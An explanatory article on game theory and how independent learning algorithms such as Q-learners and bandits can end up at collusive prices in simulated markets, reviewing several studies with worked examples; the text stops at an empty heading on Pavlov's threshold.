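# Independent Learners in Repeated Games: One-Shot Equilibrium, Learned Punishment and the Speed of Monitoring

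## Repeated games, punishment and independent learners

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice again and again and can react to what the others did before. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road play one when they post their prices each morning. Economists use repeated games to explain tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. The standard explanation is that punishment deters undercutting, because a firm that undercuts its rival gains for a day and then loses more in the price war that follows.

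Firms increasingly leave pricing to software, and some of that software learns by trial and error. In the best-known simulation of such programs, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found that the programs learned to charge well above the competitive price, and attributed the high prices to learned punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) reran the experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* and also got high prices, but concluded that retaliation does not sustain them. Understanding this disagreement requires some game theory and one learning rule.

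### Two sellers, one week

Suppose two sellers each choose a high price or a low one, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives their earnings, seller A's first.

| | B goes high | B goes low |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes high** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A goes low** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have conventional letters: $T=5$ for undercutting (the temptation), $R=4$ when both go high (the reward), $P=1$ when both go low (the punishment) and $S=0$ for the seller whose rival undercuts (the sucker's payoff). Any game with $T>R>P>S$ is a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles like this at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the story about prisoners came later. Choosing the high price is usually called "cooperate" and choosing the low price "defect".

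Whatever B does, A earns exactly 1 more by setting the low price (5 instead of 4 if B's price is high, 1 instead of 0 if it is low). The same holds for B, so both set the low price and each earns 1, although each would earn 4 if both set the high price. This outcome is the game's only static Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither seller can gain by changing price alone when the game is played once. The equilibrium is also strict, because a seller who switched alone to the high price would earn 0 instead of 1.

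### What repetition adds

Now let the sellers meet every week, with no known last week. That condition matters. If both know that the game stops after week 100, then week 100 is an ordinary one-off game and both go low. Nothing that happens in week 99 can change this, so both go low in week 99 as well, and the argument runs all the way back to the first week. (Real people mostly ignore it until the last few rounds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.)

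The discount factor, $\delta$, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on next week's payoff relative to this week's. It can represent patience or the probability that there will be a next week, and the arithmetic is the same for both. At $\delta=0.9$, earning 4 every week is worth $4+3.6+3.24+\dots = 4/(1-0.9) = 40$.

A strategy in the repeated game is a rule that sets the next price based on past play. Grim trigger goes high until anyone goes low, and then goes low forever. Tit-for-tat starts high and then copies the other seller's last price. Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, goes high if the two sellers chose the same price last week and low if they chose different ones. Equivalently, it repeats its price after earning 5 or 4 and switches after earning 1 or 0, which is why it is called win-stay, lose-shift.

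Suppose both sellers use grim trigger. Sticking to it earns $R$ every week, for a total of $R/(1-\delta)$. Undercutting earns $T$ once and $P$ in every week after that. So the high price holds when

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; T+\frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying through by $1-\delta$ and collecting terms gives

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{5-4}{5-1} = 0.25.$$

The numerator is the one-week gain from undercutting, and the denominator is how much worse a punished week is than a week of successful undercutting. At $\delta=0.9$, cooperating yields 40, while deviating yields only $5+0.9\times 1/(1-0.9)=14$. At $\delta=0.2$, deviating yields slightly more than cooperating, 5.25 against 5.00.

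The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, does the same calculation with $R=3$ instead of 4 and gets a threshold of one half. He points out that an experimenter who ran that version and found defection at $\delta=0.4$ and cooperation at $\delta=0.6$ would have measured the threshold, not a property of the learning algorithm.

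Grim trigger is as harsh as a punishment in this game can be. The other two strategies forgive, and the difference in what they cost an undercutter is large. Here is the most that a seller can earn at $\delta=0.9$ if it undercuts this week and then plays as well as it can:

| Rival's strategy | Undercutter's best stream of payoffs | Total | Loss against 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 5, then 1 forever | 14.0 | 26.0 |
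| Tit-for-tat | 5, then 0, then 4 forever | 37.4 | 2.6 |
| Pavlov | 5, then 1, then 4 forever | 38.3 | 1.7 |

Against tit-for-tat, the undercutter has to charge the high price for one week while the rival retaliates. Against Pavlov, it charges the low price in the week of retaliation, so the two prices match and both sellers then return to the high price. Undercutting loses money in all three cases, but against Pavlov it loses only about 4 percent. A player who knows the payoffs will notice that loss, but a program that has to estimate them from noisy experience might take a long time to notice it, or might never do so.

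### Threats worth carrying out

A threat should deter only if the player who made it would want to carry it out. Game theorists express this as subgame perfection, a refinement that Reinhard Selten set out in 1975. It requires the strategies to be best replies to each other after every possible history, including histories that the strategies would never produce.

Grim trigger passes when $\delta$ is at or above the threshold. Once someone has gone low, each seller expects the other to go low forever, so its best reply is to go low too.

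Tit-for-tat fails because a seller does better by overlooking a slip than by punishing it. If B slips and goes low once, tit-for-tat requires A to go low the next week, while B, copying A's last price, goes back to high. The roles then swap every week, and the two sellers keep undercutting each other in turn. A earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 26.3 at $\delta=0.9$. If A overlooked the slip, both would stay high and A's earnings would be worth 40. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, use this reasoning to explain why a pair of learners will not in general rest at tit-for-tat, whereas always defecting, grim trigger and Pavlov can all be resting points.

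Economists set a similar requirement for using the word "collusion". Calvano and colleagues require, besides high prices, a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes those prices worth keeping, because sellers might charge high prices by mistake. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trace the idea to James Friedman and Dilip Abreu. In Friedman's trigger strategy, players cooperate until someone defects, then return to the static Nash equilibrium for good. In Abreu's more general version, a player who shirks its part in the punishment sets off a new round of punishment. Under either punishment strategy, players respond to a departure from the agreed path with play that makes the departure unprofitable, and they punish because it pays, given everyone else's strategy.

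Dorner (2021) points out in *Algorithmic collusion* that when a rival cuts its price, cutting one's own may simply be the most profitable reply that week rather than a punishment. Such replies are common in ordinary competitive markets. Dorner therefore treats only costly retaliation, a cut deeper than short-run profit would call for, as strong evidence of an attempt to collude, but grants that costless retaliation can sometimes be enough to keep prices high. The two-price game cannot separate the two kinds, because the low price is the most profitable choice in any single week whatever the other seller does. If sellers can choose from more prices, an observer can at least ask whether a seller responding to a price cut went lower than short-run profit required.

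### The folk theorem, and the question it leaves

Grim trigger can keep both sellers at the high price. If the sellers are patient enough, it or a similar strategy can sustain almost any outcome. This result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

In words: take any pair of average payoffs that the players could produce by some pattern of play, and check that each player gets more than the worst the other could force on it. If the players are patient enough and see each other's past actions, then some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game delivers those payoffs. (The version that Garrido-Merchán states, from Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin in 1986, also assumes that the players share a source of random numbers and that their payoffs can vary independently enough.)

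In the running game, the worst that B can force on A is 1, by going low every week. So an average of 4 each is an equilibrium outcome for patient sellers, and so is 2 each. Some very lopsided arrangements qualify too. Suppose both go high in three weeks out of ten, and in the other seven A goes low while B stays high. A averages 4.7 and B averages only 1.2, but a patient B will accept this if the only alternative is a permanent price war worth 1 a week. Both going low forever is still an equilibrium, as it was in the one-off game.

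Saying that the players reached an equilibrium therefore excludes very little. Garrido-Merchán says that it conveys almost nothing, and that the informative question is which equilibrium a particular learning rule selected. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) likewise starts from the observation that even a proof that learners will play some equilibrium leaves open which outcome will emerge and persist. The folk theorem describes which patterns of play would be stable if players reached them, but not how players would reach them.

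A seller whose price never depends on the past cannot punish, so if neither seller has any memory, only the static Nash equilibrium is left. A single bit of memory, recording whether either seller has ever set a low price, is enough for grim trigger.

### Independent learners

An independent learner is an algorithm that updates from its own rewards and observations, with no communication and no model of how the others learn. It may see the rival's past prices, but it treats them as part of its environment that might help predict profit. Joint learning, the alternative, uses some notion of equilibrium to predict the other players' actions. Calvano and colleagues judged that approach largely unsettled and used independent learners.

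Most of the simulations use a form of independent learning known as Q-learning. The learner keeps a table with one entry for each combination of a state and an action. In the running game with one-period memory, the state is the pair of prices from last week. That makes four states, two actions in each, and eight entries. (A stateless learner, which cannot condition its price on past play, has only two.) Each entry, written $Q(s,a)$ and known as a Q-value, is a running estimate of the discounted payoff from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best-looking action from then on. After each week the learner revises one entry, the one for the state it was in and the price it chose:

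$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[\,r+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the week's profit, $s'$ is the new state, and $\alpha$, the learning rate, is the weight on the new information.

Take $\delta=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$. Last week both prices were high, and seller A's table has 20 as the value of going low in that state. A goes low, B stays high, and A earns 5. The new state is "A low, B high". Suppose the larger of A's two entries there is 10. The revised entry is

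$$0.9\times 20+0.1\times(5+0.9\times 10)=18+1.4=19.4.$$

The quantity in brackets is 14, the value of undercutting a grim-trigger rival. A's estimate has moved a tenth of the way from 20 towards it. If the quantity were 14 every time, A would need 22 such weeks to close nine-tenths of the gap. The other seven entries have not changed, so A has learned nothing this week about what the high price would have earned.

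The learner also has to try prices that look bad, since otherwise a poor starting value could stop it from ever using a good one. The simplest method is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the learner takes the action with the highest Q-value in the current state with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and picks an action at random with probability $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ with two prices, the learner chooses the price with the lower Q-value in 5 percent of weeks. Experimenters often let $\varepsilon$ shrink over time so that play settles down.

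### Why the guarantee fails with two learners

Q-learning has a convergence theorem for a single learner in a Markov decision process, where one decision-maker faces an environment that responds to each action in each state with fixed probabilities. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the table converges to the true values and the learner ends up with an optimal policy.

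The fixed odds are what a second learner takes away. Consider again the entry for going low after a week when both prices were high. Its correct value depends on what B will do next:

- If B always goes high, the value is 50, because A can undercut every week.
- If B plays Pavlov, the value is 38.3.
- If B plays grim trigger, the value is 14.
- If B has just switched to going low forever, the value is 10.

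While B is learning, it may pass through several of these rules, in which case A's 22 weeks of averaging mix evidence about B's earlier rules with evidence about its current one. B also changes partly because of A, since B's table records the consequences of A's prices, including the random ones. Each learner is therefore adapting to an opponent that its own behaviour changes, a problem called non-stationarity. Calvano and colleagues note that exploration that helps one learner is noise for the other, so there can be too much of it even before counting the profit it costs.

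Limiting memory keeps the number of states small. If the state were the whole history of prices, the number of states would grow every week and the learner would hardly ever see the same one twice. Keeping only last week's prices holds the table at eight entries. The rival's changing strategy is a separate and harder problem, which limiting memory does not solve.

No general theorem guarantees that two Q-learners will settle down, or that either will end up playing a best reply to the other. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, warn that this kind of learning can cycle or become chaotic. In practice the learners often do settle, but the researcher has to check each case afterwards.

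The check relies on the observation that the problem disappears once one side stops learning. Garrido-Merchán argues that treating the other player as part of the environment is exactly right for a frozen opponent and wrong for one that is still changing. A frozen policy runs with learning and exploration switched off, so it is a fixed rule, and finding the best reply to a fixed rule with one-period memory is an ordinary calculation over four states. Usui and Ueda build the same idea into their model by having the players take turns, so that one learns fully against a fixed opponent before the other starts. This makes the mathematics tractable but removes the simultaneous adjustment that makes the original problem hard.

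### Prices, quantities and the collusion index

Much of the evidence comes from markets with more than two prices. In Bertrand competition, sellers set prices and buyers decide how much to buy from each. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that with identical products and equal costs, the only static Nash price is equal to cost. Both sellers keep a margin, however, if buyers prefer one brand or the other.

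In Cournot competition, sellers choose quantities, and the market price falls as total output rises. Sellers collude by holding output back, which raises profits above the static Nash (or Cournot–Nash) benchmark that Wang and Wu use.

To compare results across markets, researchers place them on a common scale, the collusion index:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar{x}-x^{N}}{x^{M}-x^{N}}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average outcome once learning has finished, $x^N$ is the outcome in the static Nash equilibrium, and $x^M$ is the outcome when the sellers maximise their joint profit, as a monopolist owning both would. The measure is 0 at the static Nash outcome and 1 at the joint-profit maximum.

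Papers use different quantities for $x$. Calvano and colleagues use profits, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use prices. Studies of language models that set prices also differ. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses prices, and *Market Signal Injection* (2026) uses profits.

Similar results can look different when one study measures the index in profits and another in prices. In one representative experiment, Calvano and colleagues report an average profit index of 0.85, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report a price index of 0.67 in the same simulated market. The average price in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso is about 1.775, between a Nash price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925. If both sellers charged exactly 1.775, the profit index would be about 0.87. Profit barely changes with price near the monopoly level, so sellers whose prices are two-thirds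 of the way from Nash to monopoly already earn most of the extra profit.

Above the monopoly price, the index in prices keeps rising while the index in profits falls. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) therefore reports both, in a market of four sellers where the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. If all four charged 2.80, the index would be about 2 in prices but about −0.15 in profits, because so many customers would have stopped buying.

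Small positive values also need careful interpretation, because simulated sellers usually choose from a grid of prices that may not include the exact Nash price. Calvano and colleagues calculate that sellers who settled on the nearest grid price above the Nash price would score 12 percent on the profit measure.

An observer also can't infer from the index how the sellers are behaving. In the running game, two sellers who both go high in half the weeks and both go low in the other half average 2.5 each, for an index of 0.5. Two sellers who take turns undercutting each other also average 2.5 each, so their index is the same.

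## Learners without memory: why they should defect, and why they sometimes do not

A stateless learner in the running game has two Q-values, one for each price, and usually charges the price with the larger one. Once frozen, it charges that price every week whatever the rival does, so it cannot punish. During learning, a rival's price cut lowers the profit the learner records, but the learner responds only by revising its estimate of what its own price earns. It cannot reserve the low price for rivals that undercut.

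The low price earns A exactly 1 more than the high price, whatever B does. Without punishment, B charges the high price equally often whichever price A charges, so in the long run A's average profit will be 1 higher from the low price, and A should settle on it. The same is true for B, so the pair should end at the static Nash equilibrium.

The weak point is the assumption about B. The learner only knows what each price earned in the weeks when it charged that price, and the rival may have behaved differently in those weeks. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, turn this into a condition. Let $m_H$ be the share of A's high-price weeks in which B also went high, and $m_L$ the share of A's low-price weeks in which B also went low. A's recorded averages are then $4m_H$ for the high price and $5-4m_L$ for the low price, so the high price looks better when

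$$m_H+m_L>1.25.$$

If the two sellers' prices are unrelated, the shares add up to 1 and the condition fails. If the sellers always happen to charge the same price, the shares add up to 2, and A earns only 4 or 1. So stateless learners can end up with high prices if something makes their prices match more often than they would by chance.

### Spontaneous coupling

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* that ordinary learning can produce the matching by itself, through a mechanism they call spontaneous coupling. Their learners use epsilon-greedy exploration and update only the Q-value of the price they charged.

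Here is one cycle in the running game, with a learning rate of 0.1. The discount factor is 0 to keep the numbers small, so each Q-value is an average of past profits, weighted towards recent weeks. Both sellers initially favour the high price.

| | Prices (A, B) | Profits | A's Q-values (high, low) | B's Q-values (high, low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 4.00, 3.90 | 4.00, 3.80 |
| Week 1 | low, high | 5, 0 | 4.00, 4.01 | 3.60, 3.80 |
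| Week 2 | low, low | 1, 1 | 4.00, 3.71 | 3.60, 3.52 |
| Week 3 | high, high | 4, 4 | 4.00, 3.71 | 3.64, 3.52 |

In week 1, A tries the low price at random and earns 5, which lifts its low-price value just above its high-price value. B earns nothing, so its high-price value drops below its low-price value. Both sellers therefore charge the low price in week 2 and earn 1 each, so their low-price values fall. Their high-price values don't change, because neither charged the high price that week. A's is still 4.00, from earlier weeks when both charged the high price. In week 3 both switch back to the high price, earn 4 each, and keep charging it.

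The error arises in week 2. If A had tried the high price that week, it would have earned 0, and its value for the high price would have fallen to 3.60. Its value for the low price would have stayed at 4.01, so A would have kept favouring the low price. But A rarely tries the high price at that point, because the spell of low prices ends almost as soon as it begins.

Exploration eventually ends the high-price spell. Every time A tries the low price against a high-price rival, it earns 5, and its low-price value moves a tenth of the way towards 5. Three such experiments raise that value from 3.71 to 4.06. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, A experiments about once every 20 weeks, so three experiments take roughly 60 weeks, though B's experiments may end the spell sooner.

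To prove results about this cycle, Banchio and Mantegazza let the rounds come faster and shrink each update in proportion. In the limit, chance averages out and the Q-values follow a differential equation, which is called a fluid approximation. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the low-price value $Q_L$ moves as follows:

$$\frac{dQ_L}{dt}=\begin{cases}0.05\,\alpha\,(4.8-Q_L) & \text{while both favour the high price,}\\ -0.95\,\alpha\,(Q_L-1.2) & \text{while both favour the low price.}\end{cases}$$

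Each seller charges the low price 0.05 of the time when both favour the high price and 0.95 of the time when both favour the low price, and it earns an average of 4.8 and 1.2 respectively when it does. The low-price value rises slowly while both favour the high price, until it reaches the high-price value, and falls quickly while both favour the low price. The sellers settle where the two values are equal, at about 3.80. There the low-price value falls about 49 times as fast as it rises, so for the rise and fall to balance, the sellers have to favour the high price for 49 times as long as the low price, or 98 percent of the time.

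More exploration weakens the coupling, because each seller then learns more about the price it does not favour. Banchio and Mantegazza's prisoner's dilemma is an investment game in which a shared pool grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2. Coupling can occur only if

$$\varepsilon<1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

With $g=1.6$, their game has the same payoffs as the running game in different units, and the threshold for $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. By their formula, the learners favour the high price 98 percent of the time at $\varepsilon=0.1$, 82 percent at 0.4, and about 50 percent just below the threshold. Above the threshold, both learners settle on the low price. The discount factor does not affect these figures. Experimenters normally set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 or less, well below the threshold. Coupling is possible there but not guaranteed, because a pair that starts with a low enough value for the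 high price settles on the low price.

The proofs assume that both learners start with identical Q-values. Without that assumption the equations become chaotic, but the formula for the share of time still fits simulations well. A more serious limitation is that the coupling collapses when the learners update at different times, as *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) found.

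Coupling can also lead learners to divide a market. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers choosing which of three search keywords to bid on, where bidding on all three was always the best policy. In 18 of 50 runs, each advertiser learned not to bid on the keyword associated with the other's brand. This doubled their expected profits, from 0.3 to 0.6 per round.

### Whether the coupling lasts

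By contrast, Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that collusion between stateless learners eventually breaks down if the learners keep exploring. Their result covers a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and simple price competition. As the exploration probability approaches zero, the share of time that the pair spends at the static Nash equilibrium over an infinite horizon approaches 100 percent.

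The two results are compatible because they take different limits. Banchio and Mantegazza make the updates tiny, which removes chance, so a coupled pair never leaves its cycle. Xu and Zhao keep the size of the updates fixed, so a series of experiments eventually leads the pair to the low price, and no single experiment can then move it away.

Learners can take a very long time to reach the equilibrium. In Xu and Zhao's simulations, the time grows faster than exponentially with the discount factor. They trace this to exploration, which keeps inflating the values of bad prices. Suppose that at $\delta=0.9$ a seller's high-price value is 40 and its low-price value is 25. If it tries the low price against a low-price rival, it earns only 1, but the update raises the low-price value towards $1+0.9\times 40=37$. When the seller later adopts the low price, the profits fall short of the inflated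 value, and it goes back to the high price. When Xu and Zhao stopped at least one seller from exploring unprofitable prices, the pair reached the equilibrium in a manageable time.

Whether stateless learners cooperate also depends on how they explore. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, derives a formula that uses the learning rate and the payoffs to determine whether they cooperate or defect as experimentation dies out. Under logit exploration, where learners try a price less often the worse it looks, cooperation is possible only if they learn fast enough, according to the summary in *Learning to Charge More* (2025).

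Xu and Zhao's theorem is probably little comfort to customers. If a market would become competitive only after an astronomically large number of price changes, customers would in practice pay high prices.

### Learning from prices that nobody charged

Coupling depends on the learner updating one Q-value at a time. Suppose instead that A, after each week, also works out what its other price would have earned against B's actual price, and updates both values. In the running game the low price earns exactly 1 more whatever B did. So at a learning rate of 0.1 the gap $D=Q_L-Q_H$ follows the same rule every week:

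$$D\;\leftarrow\;0.9\,D+0.1.$$

The low price's lead over the high price approaches 1 from any starting point. Even if the high price began 2 ahead, the low price would overtake it in 11 weeks, whatever B did.

In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) compared the two kinds of updating in a simulated market. They call counterfactual updating "synchronous" and ordinary updating "asynchronous". These terms describe how a single learner updates its values, not whether the two sellers update at the same moment.

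In their market, two sellers of identical goods each have a cost of 2 and choose from 100 prices up to 10. Buyers take one unit in total from the cheaper seller, and the sellers split the sale if their prices tie. The monopoly price is 10, and the static Nash prices are 2.03 and 2.13. The sellers are stateless, myopic learners with a discount factor of 0, and they never choose a price at random. They still try many prices, because their Q-values start between 10 and 20, above any profit the market can yield. When a seller tries a price, that price's Q-value falls, and the seller switches to the price that now has the highest Q-value.

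With ordinary updating, all 100 runs settled within 4,600 rounds at prices far above the Nash level. The median price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. With counterfactual updating, all 100 runs reached a price of 2.13 after about 105 rounds.

The ordinary learners get stuck when they happen to choose the same price and each seller's share of the profit exceeds its Q-values for all other prices. At 8.34, each earns half of 6.34, or 3.17. A seller that moved to the next price down would earn about 6.2, but its Q-value for that price may be lower than 3.17 because it last tried the price against a cheaper rival and sold nothing. With no random exploration, the seller never tries that price again. Asker and colleagues prove that ordinary learners can end up at any price on the grid, depending on their starting values, while myopic learners with counterfactual updating can settle only at a static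 Nash equilibrium.

Adding sellers also made runs less likely to end above the Nash price. In sets of 1,000 runs with ordinary updating, the share that did fell from 100 percent with two sellers to 71.5 percent with three, 19.9 percent with four and 0.1 percent with ten.

More random experimentation lowered prices, but not to the Nash price. Asker and colleagues let the sellers experiment for 10,000 rounds, then switched experiments off and waited for prices to settle. The median final price was 8.03 when experiments had almost died out by the end of that period, and 4.15, about twice the Nash price, when the sellers were still experimenting in 40 percent of rounds. Building in the fact that demand falls as price rises was far more effective, since it lets a learner put bounds on what other prices could have earned.

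Banchio and Mantegazza show more generally that a learner that updates the values of all its actions at the same speed learns to play a dominant strategy whenever it has one, whatever algorithm its rival uses. Counterfactual updating is one way to equalise the speeds, but the seller must know its rival's price and how buyers would have responded to a different price of its own. The operator of a market can sometimes provide this information. After its display advertising auctions, for example, Google tells bidders the minimum bid that would have won.

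The guarantee does not cover learners that value the future and can see past prices. Asker and colleagues found that such learners' prices stayed above the Nash price even with counterfactual updating, though they were lower than with ordinary updating.

### Bandit algorithms

A company that wants to test prices might well use a bandit algorithm, a standard method for finding the best of several options while losing as little as possible on the others. The algorithms that Douglas and colleagues study keep a plain average of everything each price has earned. They differ in how they explore, and that difference determines whether two of them end up colluding. Douglas and colleagues count a pair as colluding if, from some date on, the high price has the higher average for both sellers.

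| Exploration rule | Outcome with two identical learners |
|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy with a constant $\varepsilon$ | Never collude in the long run |
| Explore-then-commit: random prices for a fixed period, then the better average forever | Sometimes collude, less often after a longer period |
| Epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon$ shrinking to zero | Sometimes collude, depending on the payoffs |
| Upper confidence bound: the best average plus a bonus for rarely tried prices | Always collude |

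With a constant $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the high price earns 3.8 on average while both sellers favour it, and the low price earns 4.8 when one of them tries it, so after enough experiments the low price has the higher average. Banchio and Mantegazza's learners also explore at a constant rate, but they repeatedly abandon the high price and return to it. Douglas and colleagues' definition does not count that as collusion, so the two results need not conflict. The learners' estimates also differ, because a bandit's average weights every past week equally and so moves less and less, while a Q-value with a fixed learning rate never stops moving.

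Under explore-then-commit, the sellers collude if they happened to match often enough while exploring. The probability of collusion is 25 percent after a single random round and falls exponentially as exploration gets longer. In the running game, Douglas and colleagues' approximation of this probability halves with about every 22 extra rounds.

When $\varepsilon$ shrinks gradually, early competition can lead to collusion later. While both sellers favour the low price, they mostly charge it at the same time, so its average payoff drops to about 1. The average payoff of the high price is 4 times the share of its trials in which the rival also priced high, so the high price does better if that share is above a quarter. When $\varepsilon$ shrinks very slowly, the expected share is almost exactly a quarter, which puts the running game on the boundary between the two outcomes. In the simulations,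 collusion was likely when the payoff from joint low prices was less than about a quarter of the payoff from joint high prices. More exploration does not reliably prevent collusion here, and can bring the sellers closer to it.

The upper confidence bound rule involves no randomness. Two copies with the same history choose the same price every week, so neither ever receives the payoff from undercutting the other. They compare only the payoff of 4 when both price high with the payoff of 1 when both price low, and they choose the high price. For reasonable settings of the exploration bonus, breaking ties at random at the start does not change the result.

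Real companies are unlikely to run perfectly matched learners, so Douglas and colleagues also simulated mismatched ones, drawing the payoffs at random for each game. When the sellers used different exploration bonuses, 41.3 percent of about 73,000 games ended in collusion. When one seller started up to 99 rounds before the other, 37.7 percent of about 71,000 games did. Small changes in the settings could change whether a game ended in collusion, and the authors found no simple pattern in which games did.

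### High prices between a learner and an optimizer

In all the cases so far, at least one seller is making a mistake, because it could earn more by undercutting its rival's current price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) describes high prices that do not depend on this kind of mistake.

The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm. A seller's regret is how much more it would have earned by charging the best single price, chosen with hindsight, in every round. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero over time, whatever the rival does. Because the sellers see each other's prices, the learner can calculate what its other prices would have earned, which prevents coupling. The second seller, the optimizer, looks for a pricing policy that is profitable against this learner. That policy may ignore the history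 and draw a price from the same distribution every round.

Suppose that production costs nothing, prices run from 0 to 1, and the cheaper seller makes the whole sale. The monopoly price is 1, and the competitive price is close to 0. The optimizer draws its price uniformly at random. If the learner charges $p$, it wins with probability $1-p$ and earns $p(1-p)$ on average, so its best price is one half. The no-regret guarantee means it will end up charging about that. The learner then earns 0.25 per round on average, the optimizer earns 0.125, and buyers pay 0.375.

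The optimizer can do much better by drawing its price from a carefully chosen distribution. Suppose the probability that its price exceeds $p$ is $0.37/p$ for any $p$ between 0.37 and 1. The learner then earns $p\times 0.37/p=0.37$ at every price in that range, and a slight adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The optimizer undercuts that price 63 percent of the time and also earns about 0.37 on average. Buyers therefore pay about 0.74, or $2/e$, on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same figure numerically for grids of up to 200 prices, though the constants in their proofs are much smaller.

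They prove that if the optimizer does at least as well as it would with uniformly random prices, prices stay at a constant fraction of the monopoly price, however fine the grid, and the learner gets a constant fraction of the monopoly profit. The two algorithms can form an approximate Nash equilibrium if the learner also satisfies a stricter condition, no-swap-regret, which requires that it could not have earned much more in hindsight by replacing each price it used with some other price. In that equilibrium, neither seller could gain more than a vanishing amount per round by switching to any other algorithm. But two no-swap-regret learners facing each other end up at competitive prices, so a regulator who tested the learner only against a copy of itself would not see the higher prices.

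This result is hard to reconcile with the definition of collusion that Calvano and colleagues use. They require a scheme of rewards and punishments, because high prices without one might be a mistake. That concern applies to coupled learners, which keep prices high even though undercutting a frozen rival would be profitable. It does not apply to the learner and the optimizer, since neither has a profitable alternative, yet neither algorithm contains an explicit threat. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition may need to be wider.

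The optimizer avoids undercutting more aggressively because the learner would adapt and lower its own price. This reaction could be called a threat, but the learner would lower its price because that was the most profitable reply, and would not cut further to make the optimizer suffer. In Dorner's terms, this is at most costless retaliation, which also occurs in ordinary competition. A ban on explicit threats would not cover it. A ban on pricing algorithms that respond to rivals' prices would not stop the bandit learners either, because, as Douglas and colleagues point out, they never see those prices.

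## Punishment strategies that learners with one-period memory can settle on

A seller that remembers last week's prices can base this week's price on whether a rival undercut it. Writing H for a high price and L for a low one, with the seller's own price first, last week's prices form one of four states, HH, HL, LH or LL. A deterministic strategy specifies one price for each state, so there are $2^4=16$ such strategies. The table shows six of them, and its last column gives the discount factors at which each strategy is a best reply to itself in the running game.

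| Strategy | After HH | After HL | After LH | After LL | Best reply to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | H | H | H | H | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | H | L | H | L | Only a tie, at $\delta=0.25$ |
| Grim trigger | H | L | L | L | $\delta>0.25$ |
| Pavlov | H | L | L | H | $\delta>1/3$ |
| Lose-shift | L | L | L | H | Never |
| Always defect | L | L | L | L | Always |

A seller in state HL has just been the victim of a price cut, so any punishment begins there.

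### Optimal against itself in every state

If two learners both stop changing, and each has learned correctly, then each one's strategy must be a best reply to the other's. Usui and Ueda look for cases in which both use the same strategy. To test a strategy, freeze seller B at it and work out the true Q-values that A faces:

$$Q(s,a)=r+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

B's strategy and the state determine B's price, and with it the profit $r$ and the next state $s'$, so there is no averaging here. The strategy passes if it specifies the price with the higher Q-value in all four states. A strategy that passes is a fixed point, meaning that a seller that learns against it ends up with the same strategy.

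The test includes states that two copies of a strategy might never reach by themselves, such as LL for two sellers who always go high. A strategy that passes is also subgame perfect, although Usui and Ueda expected the test to be weaker than subgame perfection, which covers every possible history. A rival with one-period memory reacts only to last week's prices, so every longer history reduces to one of the four states. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove subgame perfection directly for always defect and Pavlov.

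Usui and Ueda solve the equations for each of the sixteen strategies, but there is a shortcut. This week's two prices determine both this week's profits and next week's state, so A needs to know only which price the current state will lead B to charge. Apart from ties, A's best reply is therefore the same in any two states where B is about to charge the same price.

This rules out the eight strategies that respond differently to HL and LH. If both sellers use such a strategy, one goes high and the other goes low after a week of unequal prices. The strategy therefore requires each seller to choose the opposite of the price its rival is about to charge. But after HH both sellers charge the same price, which contradicts that requirement.

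Four of the remaining strategies set a high price after any week of unequal prices. All four fail because a seller can safely undercut a rival that uses one of them, since the rival sets a high price again the next week.

That leaves always defect, grim trigger, Pavlov and lose-shift. Lose-shift fails because A should undercut B after LL. B will go high this week and low the next, whatever A does now, so undercutting earns A 5 instead of 4.

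The other three pass, as Usui and Ueda found. Always defect passes at any discount factor, because a player who raises its price against it only loses money. Grim trigger passes when the discount factor is above 0.25, the threshold derived earlier.

### Pavlov's threshold

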